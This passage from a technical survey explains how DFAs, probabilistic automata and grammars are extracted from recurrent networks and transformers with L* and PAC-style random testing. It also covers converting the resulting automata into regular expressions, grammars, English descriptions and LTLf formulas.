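In two of the 2018 experiments, extraction revealed errors that ordinary testing had missed. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it made no mistakes on 40,000 training examples or 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the refinement method found that the network accepted *25.net*, *5x.nem* and *2hs.net*, none of which contains an @ sign. Random testing found no such errors in 400 seconds.

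The extraction showed that the network had learned the wrong rule, but it did not identify the rule the network had learned. After almost three minutes, L\* proposed a 134-state DFA that agreed with the network on the training examples little more often than chance.

In the other experiment, networks had to recognise strings of letters and balanced parentheses, which no DFA can do exactly. The networks correctly classified all of the roughly 44,600 training examples, which had parentheses nested up to 11 deep. L\* built DFAs that handled one level of nesting, then two, and so on, as each counterexample added a level. With refinement, the DFAs reached a depth of eight and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training examples. One late counterexample was an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted.

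With random testing, the DFAs reached a nesting depth of only two for the GRU and three for the LSTM. Balanced nesting is rare in random strings. The alphabet has 28 symbols, so a random four-symbol string has a 1 in 614,656 chance of being (()).

### Random testing with a guarantee

Random testing needs no access to the network's internal state, so it works on any classifier, and it comes with a statistical guarantee. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) suggested it for cases where the teacher is a human expert, who cannot reasonably be expected to judge a complete hypothesis. The learner instead draws random examples and checks its hypothesis against the expert's labels. *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (Mayr and Yovine, 2018) replaced the expert with a neural network.

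The test gives a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. The user chooses a distribution of traces, a tolerated error rate ε and a tolerated risk δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, a DFA that passes the test disagrees with the network on less than a fraction ε of traces from that distribution.

For the i-th equivalence query, the test draws this many traces, rounded up:

rᵢ = (1/ε)(i·ln 2 − ln δ)

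If the network and the DFA agree on all of these traces, the test accepts the DFA. Otherwise it returns a trace on which they differ as a counterexample. The formula for rᵢ limits the total risk of accepting a bad DFA to δ. A DFA that is wrong on more than a share ε of traces passes r independent draws with probability at most (1 − ε)ʳ, which is less than e^(−εr). With r = rᵢ, this exponential bound equals δ/2ⁱ. The risks over all rounds therefore add up to at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + …, which never exceeds δ. The number of traces has to grow from round to round because each new DFA is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck.

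With ε = δ = 0.05, the first round needs 74 traces, the second 88 and the tenth 199. These numbers do not depend on the size of the network or the alphabet. *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs* (Ghosh and Neider, 2020) uses the same sample-size calculation to test temporal formulas instead of DFAs.

The guarantee offers little protection against rare faults. If a fault affects one trace in 10,000, then 74 draws find it with probability 1 − 0.9999⁷⁴, or about 0.7%. For example, a network may have learned the a-then-b rule for connections and certificate checks, and the test may draw its traces from real logs. If only one log in 10,000 contains a late check that separates the two rules, the test will almost certainly accept the two-state DFA, which allows late checks. The guarantee still holds, because an error rate of 0.01% is far below 5%, but a reader of the DFA would wrongly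 conclude that the network accepts late checks. With ε = 0.0001, the first round needs 36,889 traces. A network can classify that many quickly, so there is little need to use a sample as small as 74.

### When no DFA passes the test

L\* may never finish on a network, because the network's language may not be regular. Mayr and Yovine therefore use a version called Bounded-L\*, which stops when the DFA exceeds a maximum number of states or the queries exceed a maximum length. The last DFA has then usually failed its test, but the number of disagreements still limits how wrong it can be. If k of r traces showed a disagreement, Mayr calculates that the error rate is below

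(1/(r − k)) · (ln C(r, k) − ln δ)

with confidence 1 − δ, where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from r. One disagreement among 88 traces gives a limit of about 8.6%, and three give about 17%.

Mayr tested the method on LSTMs, with ε = δ = 0.05 in most experiments. One LSTM was trained to recognize a language but misclassified 43% of test traces. The DFAs extracted from it, with 11 to 13 states, disagreed with the network on less than 5% of traces, so they described its actual behavior better than the intended language did. For another LSTM, which misclassified 33% of test traces, every extracted DFA disagreed with the network on more than 5% of traces.

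The results also varied between runs, because each run draws different random traces. Twenty runs on the first of these networks gave six different DFAs. Twenty runs on the second gave eleven, with between 4 and 27 states. Two people who extract a DFA from the same network may therefore get quite different descriptions of it.

An experiment with a model of an online shop shows how an extracted DFA can hide a network's fault. The LSTM had to accept valid sequences of actions, such as opening a session, adding a product to the cart and buying. It was wrong on only one in 16,000 test sequences. Yet it accepted a sequence in which the customer adds a product, empties the cart, looks at products again and then buys with an empty cart. Most of the extracted DFAs, including one with five states that Mayr examines, correctly reject this sequence. Someone who read only such a DFA would have concluded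 that the network never allows a purchase with an empty cart. The fault became visible when Mayr compared the DFA with the network on that sequence.

### Probabilistic automata from language models

A language model gives a probability for each possible next symbol rather than accepting or rejecting a trace. The matching automaton is a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA), in which each state has a probability for every next symbol and for stopping. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) adapts L\* to extract PDFAs from recurrent language models.

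Each cell of the observation table now holds the probability of the suffix's last symbol, given everything before it. The probability of a whole trace would be less useful, because it shrinks towards zero as traces get longer, which would make all long traces look alike.

Two rows from a neural network are almost never exactly equal, so the algorithm treats them as matching if their corresponding entries differ by at most a tolerance t. Matching is not transitive. With t = 0.1, a probability of 0.30 matches 0.38 and 0.38 matches 0.46, but 0.30 does not match 0.46. The algorithm therefore sorts prefixes into clusters in which every pair matches, then splits them further until each symbol leads from a cluster to only one cluster. For equivalence queries, it compares the PDFA with the network on up to 500 random samples.

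The main measure of error was how often the PDFA and the network disagreed about the most likely next symbol. On networks trained on small PDFAs, the algorithm recovered the original structure. In one of these PDFAs, the probabilities depend on whether the numbers of 0s and 1s so far are even or odd. The PDFA extracted from the network trained on it had four states and no errors. An n-gram model, which predicts from only the last few symbols, disagreed with the network 19% of the time.

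The n-gram models did better on more realistic data. Weiss and colleagues used ten languages from a prediction competition, some artificial and some from natural language, software and biology. The PDFAs had the lowest error on three small artificial languages, and the n-gram models had the lowest on six languages. On one of those six, the PDFA disagreed with the network 30% of the time, and the n-gram model disagreed with it 10% of the time. The PDFA had almost 5,000 states and the n-gram model had over 186,000 table entries, so neither was readable.

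The tolerance t strongly affects the size and error of the extracted PDFA. For one artificial language, t = 0.1 gave a PDFA with a single state and an error of 38%. Setting t = 0.05 and removing the usual cut-offs for rare symbols gave a PDFA with 152 states and an error of 9%.

Later work has extended the approach. *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries* (2024) extracts PDFAs from models that output only the probability of a whole trace. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) gives a common mathematical framework for the different ways of deciding which prefixes are alike.

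A language model can also serve as a classifier. In the extended version of their 2018 paper, Weiss and colleagues accept a trace if every symbol in it, and the stop at its end, has at least a chosen probability, which lets them extract an ordinary DFA. Since language models need no negative examples, this is another way to learn a DFA from positive traces only.

### How extraction fails

The most visible failure is a DFA that keeps growing. L\* treats every answer as correct, so it cannot ignore a network's odd mistakes as noise, the way DISC can ignore wrong labels. Weiss and colleagues trained networks on targets with 10 states and 10 symbols, which the smaller networks learned poorly. For LSTMs with 50 hidden values per layer, raising the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds increased the average DFA size from 116 to 810 states, but agreement on long traces rose only from 85% to 90%. A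 DFA that size is too large for a reader to use, although it shows that the network's behaviour is far more complicated than its target.

Large alphabets slow the process even when the DFA is small, because the observation table needs a row for every symbol after every upper prefix. With the 741 possible symbols of the Crystal Island game, four upper prefixes require almost 3,000 lower rows. If the symbols are numbers, there may be infinitely many. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) presents a method that handles very large or infinite alphabets and learns from recorded traces instead of queries.

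*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (2025) uses automata that can store values and compare them with later ones. Its random test allows the automaton and the network to disagree on some traces. For example, if they disagree on at most 30 of 600 random traces, they agree on at least 90% of traces, with 95% confidence.

When a network's language is not regular, the counterexamples tend to follow a pattern. In the parentheses example, each one was a level deeper than the last. A reader who sees this can guess that a grammar would fit better than a DFA. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) extracts grammars for nested languages, using the same formula for the number of random tests. The method needs only accept or reject answers, so it also works on transformers.

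The hardest failure to notice is a DFA that is too simple, because it looks just like a correct one. It arises when the equivalence test doesn't include the traces on which the DFA and the network disagree. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) describes the same problem in ordinary software, when learning DFAs that characterise the inputs that trigger a bug. The randomised equivalence test sometimes missed a counterexample, so a model that was too small passed. Repeating the extraction with new random traces, or with traces from a different distribution, can reveal the problem but cannot rule it out.

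A method can also restrict which traces it tests without the user noticing. da Silva and Yovine found this in an earlier algorithm for nested languages, which never runs the network on traces with unbalanced brackets and records them all as rejected. For a transformer trained on balanced brackets, the algorithm produced an automaton with two states. When da Silva and Yovine also tested the transformer on unbalanced traces, the automaton grew to as many as 53 states, because the transformer accepted some of those traces.

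## Writing an automaton as a regular expression or a grammar

Software can derive a regular expression from any DFA. The conversion preserves the language, so an expression made from an extracted DFA is exactly as faithful to the network as the DFA is.

### Removing states one at a time

The usual method is state elimination, which *Automata and rational expressions* (2015) credits to Brzozowski and McCluskey. It uses a diagram whose arrows carry expressions instead of single symbols, and it removes states until only one arrow is left. Morazán and Minić (2024), in *Finite-State Automaton To/From Regular Expression Visualization*, describe teaching software that carries out these steps:

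1. Add a new start state, with an ε arrow to the DFA's initial state, and a new final state, with an ε arrow from every accepting state.
2. Where several arrows run from one state to another, replace them with one arrow that offers a choice between their labels.
3. Remove one of the original states, r. For every arrow into r from a state i, with label A, and every arrow out of r to a state j, with label B, add an arrow from i to j with label AB. If r has a loop with label C, the new label is AC\*B.
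4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the two new states remain. The label between them is the regular expression.

If there was already an arrow from i to j with label D, the combined label is D|AC\*B. D covers the direct route from i to j, and AC\*B covers the route through r, where the trace enters through A, goes round the loop C any number of times and leaves through B. If i and j are the same state, the new arrow is a loop.

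In the a-then-b classifier, the trap q2 can go first, because no accepted trace passes through it. State q0 then has a loop labelled b|c and an arrow to q1 labelled a, and q1 has an arrow back labelled b. Removing q1 adds ab to the loop on q0, which becomes b|c|ab. Removing q0 leaves

(b|c|ab)\*

An accepted trace is thus a series of blocks, each of which is b, c or ab.

The even-a classifier differs in that p1 has a loop of its own, labelled b|c. Removing p1 adds a(b|c)\*a to the loop on p0, and removing p0 leaves

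(b|c|a(b|c)\*a)\*

The a's come in pairs, with any number of b's and c's between the two a's in each pair. No LTLf formula can describe this classifier, but its regular expression is short.

### How the order changes the length

The order in which states are removed does not affect the language, but it can affect the length of the expression. For the a-then-b classifier, removing q0 before q1 gives (b|c)\*|(b|c)\*a(b(b|c)\*a)\*b(b|c)\*, which has 12 letters instead of 4.

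Gruber and Holzer (2014), in *From Finite Automata to Regular Expressions and Back*, give a larger example. A software buffer holds up to six packets, a adds a packet and b removes one. The DFA has seven states, one for each number of packets from 0 to 6, and accepts a trace if the buffer never overflows and ends up empty. Removing the states in the order 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 gives

(a(a(a(a(a(ab)\*b)\*b)\*b)\*b)\*b)\*

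The order 0, 2, 4, 6, 1, 5, 3 gives a longer expression. With Y standing for (ab|ba)\*, it is

ε|aYb|aYaa(ab|ba|bbYaa|aaYbb)\*bbYb

The first expression has 12 letters and stars nested six deep, while the second has 40 letters, with every Y written out, and stars nested only two deep. Gruber and Holzer suspect that no expression for such buffers can be both short and shallow. Length is therefore an imperfect measure of readability, though here the shorter expression is probably also clearer, because its nesting matches how the buffer fills.

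For some DFAs, every expression is long. Removing a state can combine four earlier labels (A, B, C and D) into one, making labels about four times as long. With n states and k symbols, the final expression has at most k × 4ⁿ letters. In 1976, Ehrenfeucht and Zeiger found languages that have an automaton with n states but no expression with fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹ letters, which is 512 letters for ten states. The alphabets of these languages grow with the square of the number of states, but later work, including Gruber and Holzer's, proved that growth can be exponential even with two symbols. For two symbols, the best upper bound in Gruber and Holzer's survey is proportional to 1.588ⁿ.

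Counting two things at once is enough to cause this growth. Suppose a classifier accepts a trace when the number of a's is a multiple of m and the number of b's is a multiple of n, with m no larger than n. A DFA needs m × n states, but the length of the shortest regular expression grows exponentially with m. Each condition has a short expression by itself, but regular expressions have no "and" operator to combine them. Two expressions, with a note that a trace must match both, would be easier to read.

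Finding the shortest expression is also hard. Moreira, Nabais and Reis (2010), in *State Elimination Ordering Strategies*, note that no efficient algorithm can even approximate it unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different, P and PSPACE, are equal. Programs therefore choose the order by rules of thumb:

- McNaughton and Yamada proposed in 1960 to leave the states with the most arrows until last.
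- A later rule multiplies each state's number of incoming arrows by its number of outgoing arrows, ignoring loops, and removes the state with the lowest product. It recalculates the products after every removal.
- Delgado and Morais refined this rule in 2004 to take account of the lengths of the labels, because a removal copies long labels as well as short ones.
- Another rule counts the cycles that pass through each state.

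In the buffer, state 6 has one arrow in and one out, so its product is 1, while the other states have a product of 4. Removing state 6 leaves state 5 with a product of 1, and so on down to state 0, so the product rule produces the 12-letter expression. The order that gave 40 letters starts by removing four states that have no arrows between them. That strategy has a proven limit on the length of the result, but it gives a longer expression here. Gruber and Holzer report that in tests on random DFAs, Delgado and Morais's rule gave the best results in most cases, ahead of strategies with proven limits.

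Software can then simplify the expression. For example, ε|rr\* becomes r\* for any expression r, and (a\*b\*)\* becomes (a|b)\*. Gruber and Holzer describe a normal form that removes redundant stars like those in the second example without changing the language or making the expression longer.

### From a DFA to a grammar

Translating a DFA into a context-free grammar is simpler and causes no such growth. Each state becomes a variable. A transition from q to q′ on the symbol σ becomes the rule q → σ q′, and each accepting state q also gets the rule q → ε. Without its trap, the a-then-b classifier has these rules, with bars between the alternatives:

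- Q0 → a Q1 | b Q0 | c Q0 | ε
- Q1 → b Q0

The grammar derives the trace c a b from Q0 in four steps: c Q0, c a Q1, c a b Q0 and c a b. The variable at the end of each intermediate string is the DFA's current state, so every accepted trace has exactly one derivation. A trace that ends in a has no derivation because Q1 has no ε rule.

The grammar has at most one rule for each transition and one for each accepting state. But it is hardly more readable than the table, since it holds the same information in different notation. Substituting the only rule for Q1 into the first line gives Q0 → a b Q0 | b Q0 | c Q0 | ε, which is a little more readable and has the same three blocks as the regular expression.

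Rules of this form add symbols only at one end, so they cannot express nesting. Grammars are most useful for classifiers that no DFA can describe.

### Grammars for networks that handle nesting

When L\* learns balanced parentheses, each successive DFA handles one more level of nesting. Yellin and Weiss (2021) base their method for extracting grammars on this pattern in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*. They compare each DFA with the next, find the piece that L\* added, and look for a rule that would add such pieces repeatedly.

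Suppose a network has learned to accept one or more a's followed by the same number of b's. The first DFA accepts ab, the next also accepts aabb, and the one after that also accepts aaabbb. Each step inserts another ab between an a and its matching b. The method records this as a rule and converts it into the grammar S → a b | a S b, which allows nesting to any depth.

Real sequences of DFAs are messier, because the network makes mistakes and L\* does not always add one piece at a time. Yellin and Weiss therefore discard any piece that appears only once. Without this threshold, wrong pieces made the grammars incorrect. The method often missed correct rules when the threshold was higher.

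They tested the method on 15 artificial languages, training a small LSTM on 10,000 examples of each. They inspected the resulting grammars and judged ten correct, one partly correct and four wrong. The method recovered the languages of balanced brackets with two and four types of bracket. With three types, it missed some rules and added a false one because an incorrect piece happened to appear twice. Three of the four failures were on languages whose brackets had alternative spellings, each several symbols long, such as ab or cd. L\* added the alternatives in separate steps, and the method could not combine them into one rule. In the fourth failure, the extracted DFAs were wrong, and the resulting grammar allowed unbalanced parentheses.

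A grammar counts as correct here if it matches the language the network was meant to learn, even where the network behaves differently. A network with fixed numerical precision can handle nesting only up to some depth, and Yellin and Weiss deliberately look for a grammar that continues beyond it. This helps to recover the intended rule or to correct the network on deeply nested inputs, but it is a drawback for checking the network, because the grammar can be right where the network is wrong. The pieces that the method discards as noise may also be real mistakes by the network, which a person checking it most needs to find.

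Barbot, Bollig and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning*, instead learn visibly pushdown grammars, in which each symbol always opens a level of nesting, always closes one or always does neither. Each balanced trace then corresponds to exactly one tree. An opening symbol has two branches, one for the contents of the brackets and one for the closing symbol and everything after it. The method uses a version of L\* for trees to learn an automaton that accepts the right trees, then converts the automaton into a grammar. It tests a proposed grammar by combining random sampling with a guided search through the network's internal states.

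Da Silva and Yovine found that this earlier algorithm never runs the network on unbalanced traces. They tried 24,228 unbalanced inputs on 15 languages that fit the method's assumptions, and the targets correctly rejected all of them. The transformer trained on balanced brackets accepted 9,535 of 12,001. These inputs were not a random sample, so the figures do not give an error rate. Yet in their comparison, the grammar extracted with these inputs accepted the same balanced traces as the one extracted without them. The simpler version has two rules and describes balanced brackets perfectly. A visibly pushdown grammar can generate only balanced traces, so it cannot represent the transformer's mistakes, and someone who read only the grammar would conclude that the transformer had learned the task.

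The 53-state automaton does represent mistakes of this kind, but it is much harder to read because converting it gave 259 rules, most of them duplicates or unreachable. Cleaning up such output is harder than for DFAs, because a visibly pushdown language may not have a unique smallest automaton. da Silva and Yovine partly deal with this by listing the unbalanced traces that the transformer accepted, grouped by whether they have too many opening or too many closing brackets. A short grammar with a list of exceptions may be more useful to a reader than a complete grammar with hundreds of rules.

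Other recent methods learn nested structure from examples or from existing software. *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars* (Muškardin and Burgstaller, 2025) starts from labelled traces. In its small bracket example, a standard DFA learner returned a model of size 5, while the paper's method returned one of size 3. V-Star (Jia and Tan, 2024) infers from a program's inputs which symbols open and close a level of nesting.

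Readability has also become an explicit goal. *Incremental Context-free Grammar Inference in Black Box Settings* (2024) criticizes earlier methods for poor readability and presents one that builds a grammar from the simplest structures upwards. *Black-box Context-free Grammar Inference for Readable & Natural Grammars* (2025) aims to produce usable grammars for larger languages. Both methods need only sample inputs and a parser that accepts or rejects new ones. A neural classifier can also accept or reject inputs, so in principle it could replace the parser.

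### Making the output easier to read

Gruber and Holzer call regular expressions well suited to human users, while Erwig and Gopinath (2012), in *Explanations for Regular Expressions*, call them inherently hard to understand. The length of the expressions may explain much of this disagreement. Of the 2,799 expressions that Erwig and Gopinath found in an online collection, 800 were at least 100 characters long. The notation has no way to name a part, so an expression that uses the same part five times must write it out five times.

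Their software adds the names. It replaces each repeated part of an expression with a name and shows fixed punctuation, such as the two slashes in a date, separately. It also suggests what parts are for by comparing them with a collection of labelled expressions. If the user agrees that a part stands for the months with 31 days, the software gives it that name. A long expression for dates then becomes a choice between three lines, one of which is *february/29-days* followed by a year. Readers can easily see from this line that the expression accepts 29 February in every year, which few would notice in the original.

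In one version of the same date expression, the part for days accepts any digit from 0 to 2 followed by any digit, so it accepts day 00, although the explanation gives the range as 1 to 31. The part's name hides this error because it describes what the part was presumably meant to accept. When the purpose is to check a classifier, software should therefore confirm that each named part accepts exactly the strings its definition allows.

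Erwig and Gopinath's software suggested a purpose for 440 of 1,513 parts of regular expressions for dates and times. In a sample of 280 parts, it flagged 39 that might accept strings they shouldn't. Erwig and Gopinath did not test the software's explanations on readers.

Merging symbols also shortens an expression. Two symbols can share a name without loss if, from every state, the DFA moves to the same next state on both. In the even-a classifier, b and c meet this condition. If x stands for either, the expression becomes (x|ax\*a)\*. In the a-then-b classifier they do not, because from q1, b leads back to q0 and c leads to the trap. In their diagrams, Shvo and colleagues similarly use an arrow marked "o/w", for "otherwise", to cover every symbol that has no arrow of its own. Without it, a state in a Crystal Island diagram could need labels for hundreds of symbols.

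Diagrams can also leave out arrows that carry no information. Morazán and Minić compare their software with JFLAP, an older teaching tool that draws an arrow between every pair of states during state elimination, even where no transition exists. Their software omits the arrows for missing transitions and lets users step backwards as well as forwards, so they can see where each part of the final expression came from.

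Their software can also generate example traces by choosing branches and numbers of repetitions at random. For the a-then-b classifier, it might produce *b*, *c a b* and *a b a b*. These examples fit the correct rule, but also the wrong rule that every a has a b somewhere after it. Only a rejected trace such as *a c b* distinguishes the two rules. Readers therefore need both accepted and rejected traces, and software can generate the rejected ones in the same way after swapping the DFA's accepting and non-accepting states.

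Templates can turn some facts about a DFA into English. Shvo and colleagues use three, for replacing, inserting and deleting a symbol, to explain how a rejected trace could have been accepted. The deletion template produced the sentence about the *read* call in the DroidKungFu4 log. The templates do not give positions, so the sentences they produce can be ambiguous. For example, the a-then-b classifier rejects *a b a c* and would accept it without the second *a*, but a sentence that mentions only the removal of "a" could equally refer to the first, and removing that one would not get the trace accepted. The published insertion template also has its two symbols in the wrong order, judging by the accompanying definition, although the paper's example sentence is correct.

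### Does the English version describe the same language?

Shvo and colleagues go furthest towards plain language with their office example. An agent walks through a building with two offices, an exit, three hallways, two restrooms and a coffee machine, and a four-state DFA predicts whether the agent is going for coffee. They convert the DFA into a regular expression, which they describe as "only decipherable to a subset of computer scientists".

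Names make the expression more manageable. The DFA treats the two restrooms alike in every state, and the two offices as well, so each pair can share a name. Two recurring parts can have names too:

- *free* is any symbol except a restroom, H2 or H3;
- *away* is any symbol except an office, H1 or H2.

The expression is then

(free\* (H2|H3) away\* (H1|H2))\* free\* coffee any\*

Shvo and colleagues instead reword it in English. The agent must not first visit a restroom. It then repeats two steps zero or more times, which are to "eventually do H2 or H3" and then, without visiting an office, "eventually do H1 or H2". "Other events", excluding the restrooms, may follow, then coffee must occur, and anything may happen after that.

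Software can check a regular expression by converting it back into a DFA and comparing that DFA with the original. An English sentence has no fixed conversion, so the practical test is to try traces that plausible readings of the sentence would classify differently.

| Trace | DFA | A reading of the English that gives the opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| H2, coffee | rejects | "Other events" can be anything except a restroom, so H2 is allowed |
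| B, H1, coffee | accepts | "Other events" excludes every place already mentioned, so B and H1 are not allowed |
| H2, H1, restroom, H1, coffee | rejects | "Eventually" can refer to the second H1, so the restroom comes during the part that excludes only offices |
| H2, restroom, H1, coffee | accepts | The agent must not visit a restroom at any time before coffee |

The English sentence therefore does not determine the language. A reader would have to guess that "other events" excludes H2 and H3 as well as the restrooms, that "eventually" means the next occurrence, and that the ban on restrooms is lifted during part of each round. The regular expression specifies all of this. The first trace is the clearest case, because the English leaves out two of the four symbols that the expression excludes just before the coffee. The second trace is one of the paths in the training data, so a reader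 who misread the sentence there would misjudge an ordinary case.

An exact English version is possible if it follows the DFA's states:

- The classifier has two modes, on and off, and starts in the on mode.
- In the on mode, coffee makes the answer yes for good, a restroom makes it no for good, and H2 or H3 switches the mode to off.
- In the off mode, H1 or H2 switches the mode back to on, and an office makes the answer no for good.
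- Nothing else has any effect, and if the trace ends without a final answer, the answer is no.

This version is longer and describes a procedure instead of a pattern, but it assigns every trace one label. It also shows that coffee has no effect in the off mode. If the agent goes from H2 straight to the coffee machine and stops there, the classifier labels it as not going for coffee. The DFA labels all the training data correctly, but that data contained only shortest paths, so its accuracy there does not reveal this behaviour.

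## Translating an automaton into temporal logic

Only some DFAs have an equivalent LTLf formula, although every DFA has an equivalent regular expression. Even when an LTLf formula exists, the known general methods can produce a very large one. It is often more practical to list temporal properties that hold for every trace the DFA accepts.

### Which automata have a formula

A language is star-free if people can build it from single symbols using choice, sequence and "not", but no repetition. What counts is whether some expression of this kind exists. The expression (b|c|ab)\* for the a-then-b classifier contains a star, but its language is star-free because another description avoids the star:

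not (any a | any a (a|c) any)

Here *any* stands for all traces, which is "not" applied to the empty set. The description excludes traces that end in *a* and traces in which *a* is immediately followed by *a* or *c*.

LTLf can describe exactly the star-free languages. De Giacomo and colleagues note that LTLf is as expressive as first-order logic over finite traces. Statements in this logic refer to positions in a trace and their order, such as "some position has an a and a later one has a b". *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) proves that first-order logic describes exactly the star-free languages.

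Another test uses the DFA itself and goes back to a theorem Schützenberger proved in 1965. A language is star-free if and only if its smallest DFA has no counting cycle. A counting cycle is a trace that, when repeated, takes the DFA through two or more different states and back to the first. In *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic*, Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert (2022) call automata without such cycles counter-free.

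The even-a classifier fails the test because the single symbol a forms a counting cycle. Reading a moves the classifier from p0 to p1, and reading a again returns it to p0.

The a-then-b classifier passes because it has no counting cycle. No trace leads out of the trap q2, so such a cycle would have to switch between q0 and q1. The same trace would then have to lead from q0 to q1 and from q1 to q0. That is impossible, because the DFA enters q1 only on an a and q0 only on a b or a c, so the trace would need two different last symbols.

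Software can run the test by working out what each trace does to every state. There are infinitely many traces, but only finitely many effects. The a-then-b classifier has six:

| Trace | From q0 | From q1 | From q2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | q0 | q1 | q2 |
| a | q1 | q2 | q2 |
| b | q0 | q0 | q2 |
| c | q0 | q2 | q2 |
| ba | q1 | q1 | q2 |
| aa | q2 | q2 | q2 |

Every other trace has the same effect as one of these. The language is star-free if repeating any trace eventually stops changing the effect. Here, aa has a different effect from a, but aaa has the same effect as aa, and repeating any of the other five traces never changes its effect. In the even-a classifier, a trace can only leave the states alone or swap them, and repeating a alternates between these two effects forever.

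A DFA with n states can have up to nⁿ effects, which is ten billion for ten states, although most DFAs have far fewer. *From Interpolating Formulas to Separating Languages and Back Again* (2025) reports that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm that is fast on every DFA is unlikely to exist. The software also has to minimize the DFA first, because redundant states can create a counting cycle even when a formula for the language exists. For example, a DFA over the alphabet {a} with two accepting states has a counting cycle if the letter *a* moves it from each state to the other, but it accepts every trace, so the formula "true" describes its language.

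Boker and colleagues prove that a formula whose temporal operators are nested n deep has the same truth value on every trace made up only of a's and longer than n. The even-a classifier gives different answers for n+1 and n+2 a's, so no formula can do the counting needed to match it. A formula can match it on all traces up to a fixed length, but the nesting must get deeper as that length grows.

The test shows that no LTLf formula describes the coffee classifier that Shvo and colleagues use as their running example. The hallway H2 switches the classifier between its on and off modes, so H2 is a counting cycle. The classifier rejects *H2, coffee*, accepts *H2, H2, coffee* and rejects *H2, H2, H2, coffee*.

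The counting is probably an accident of training. The training traces were shortest paths, which never visit the same place twice, so they contain no evidence about repeated visits. If a sensor reported the agent's position every second, the label could depend on whether the agent spent an odd or even number of seconds in H2. A counting cycle is therefore worth showing to anyone judging the classifier, even if they don't want a formula.

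### Confirming that a formula matches

The a-then-b classifier has the formula G(a → X b). Software can confirm this by converting the formula back into an automaton. In De Giacomo and colleagues' method, each state of the new automaton records what the rest of the trace must satisfy.

| State | What the rest of the trace must satisfy | If the trace ends here, strong next | If the trace ends here, weak next |
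|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | G(a → X b) | accept | accept |
| q1 | the next symbol is b, and G(a → X b) | reject | accept |
| q2 | impossible | reject | reject |

Reading *b* or *c* in q0 leaves the requirement unchanged. Reading *a* in q0 adds the requirement that the next symbol be *b*, and any other symbol violates it permanently. Strong and weak next differ only on traces that end in q1, such as *b a*, and the languages they produce are both star-free.

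This method generally produces a nondeterministic automaton (one that can have several possible next states), and the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. Standard algorithms can then make it deterministic and compare it with the original DFA.

### How an exact translation works

Translating a DFA into a formula is much harder than the reverse. A formula has no states, so it has to express the DFA's memory through conditions on the symbols. The DFA's state also depends on the symbols already read, while the truth of an LTLf formula depends on the symbols still to come.

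Boker and colleagues first split the DFA into a cascade, a sequence of simpler automata. Each component reads the input symbol together with the current states of all the components before it. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem guarantees such a split for every DFA. If the DFA is counter-free, every component can be a reset automaton, in which each symbol it reads either leaves every state unchanged or sends all states to the same one. A reset automaton therefore only has to store the last resetting symbol it read.

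The a-then-b classifier splits into two reset automata with two states each:

- The first remembers whether the latest symbol was an a. An a resets it to "yes", and b and c reset it to "no".
- The second remembers whether the trace has broken the rule. It moves to "broken" for good if it reads an a or a c while the first component is still at "yes".

The cascade accepts if the first component ends in state "no" and the second has not entered "broken". The even-a classifier cannot be split into reset automata, because some component would have to swap its states on an a.

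The second stage turns the cascade into reachability formulas. Each one is true when the cascade gets from one combination of states to another without first passing through a forbidden one. For a cascade with no components, this is an until formula. Each added component requires two cases, one where it keeps its state along the way and one where it changes state. Both cases use formulas for the cascade without that component. The formula for the whole classifier is true when the run ends in an accepting combination of states.

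This construction can make the formula extremely long. For a counter-free DFA with n states, the cascade may need up to 2ⁿ components with 2ⁿ states each. Each component can triple the nesting depth and raise the length bound to the fourth power. The cascade above has only two components and three symbols, and G(a → X b) describes the whole classifier, but the bound on the length of one reachability formula is still about 10³⁶.

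Boker and colleagues designed their method mainly for infinite traces, where the formula's worst-case length is triple exponential in the number of states, n. For finite traces, they cite an earlier translation by Wilke that is double exponential. Ignoring constants, a double exponential length of 2 to the power 2ⁿ is 256 for three states and over four billion for five.

These figures are upper limits, and the shortest formula may be far smaller. Boker and colleagues know of no proof that formulas must grow faster than linearly with the size of the DFA, and they prove that linear growth is enough when the alphabet has only one symbol. But no known general method reliably finds the short formulas.

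Even writing the cascade down can take exponential space. With ten two-state components and three input symbols, the last component needs transitions for 3 × 2⁹ = 1,536 combinations of input symbol and earlier components' states. In *The Σ-Chain Product*, Borelli, Bresolin and colleagues (2026) reduce this number to six by letting each component read only the input symbol and the state of the component just before it. They translate such chains of reset automata into formulas whose length grows only with the square of the chain's size. It is not yet known whether every star-free language has such a chain.

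Their formulas look backwards from the end of the trace. For the a-then-b classifier, a backward-looking formula would express that the last symbol is not an a and that no a or c came right after an a. These two conditions correspond to the two components. Backward-looking formulas can describe the same languages as LTLf, but *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) notes that neither logic is always more compact.

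Readers of an automatically translated formula would therefore probably see the structure of the cascade instead of the idea behind the classifier. Fitting a short formula to labelled traces avoids this, but that formula may not match the DFA exactly.

### Logics that cover every regular language

Richer logics can describe the DFAs that LTLf cannot. De Giacomo and colleagues use linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which adds regular expressions to LTLf. The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ is true if some stretch of the trace, starting at the present position, matches the regular expression ρ and φ is true right after it. The formula *end* is true when no symbols are left. Any regular expression ρ therefore becomes the LDLf formula ⟨ρ⟩end. With a semicolon for sequence and a plus sign for choice, the even-a classifier becomes

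⟨(b + c + a;(b + c)\*;a)\*⟩end

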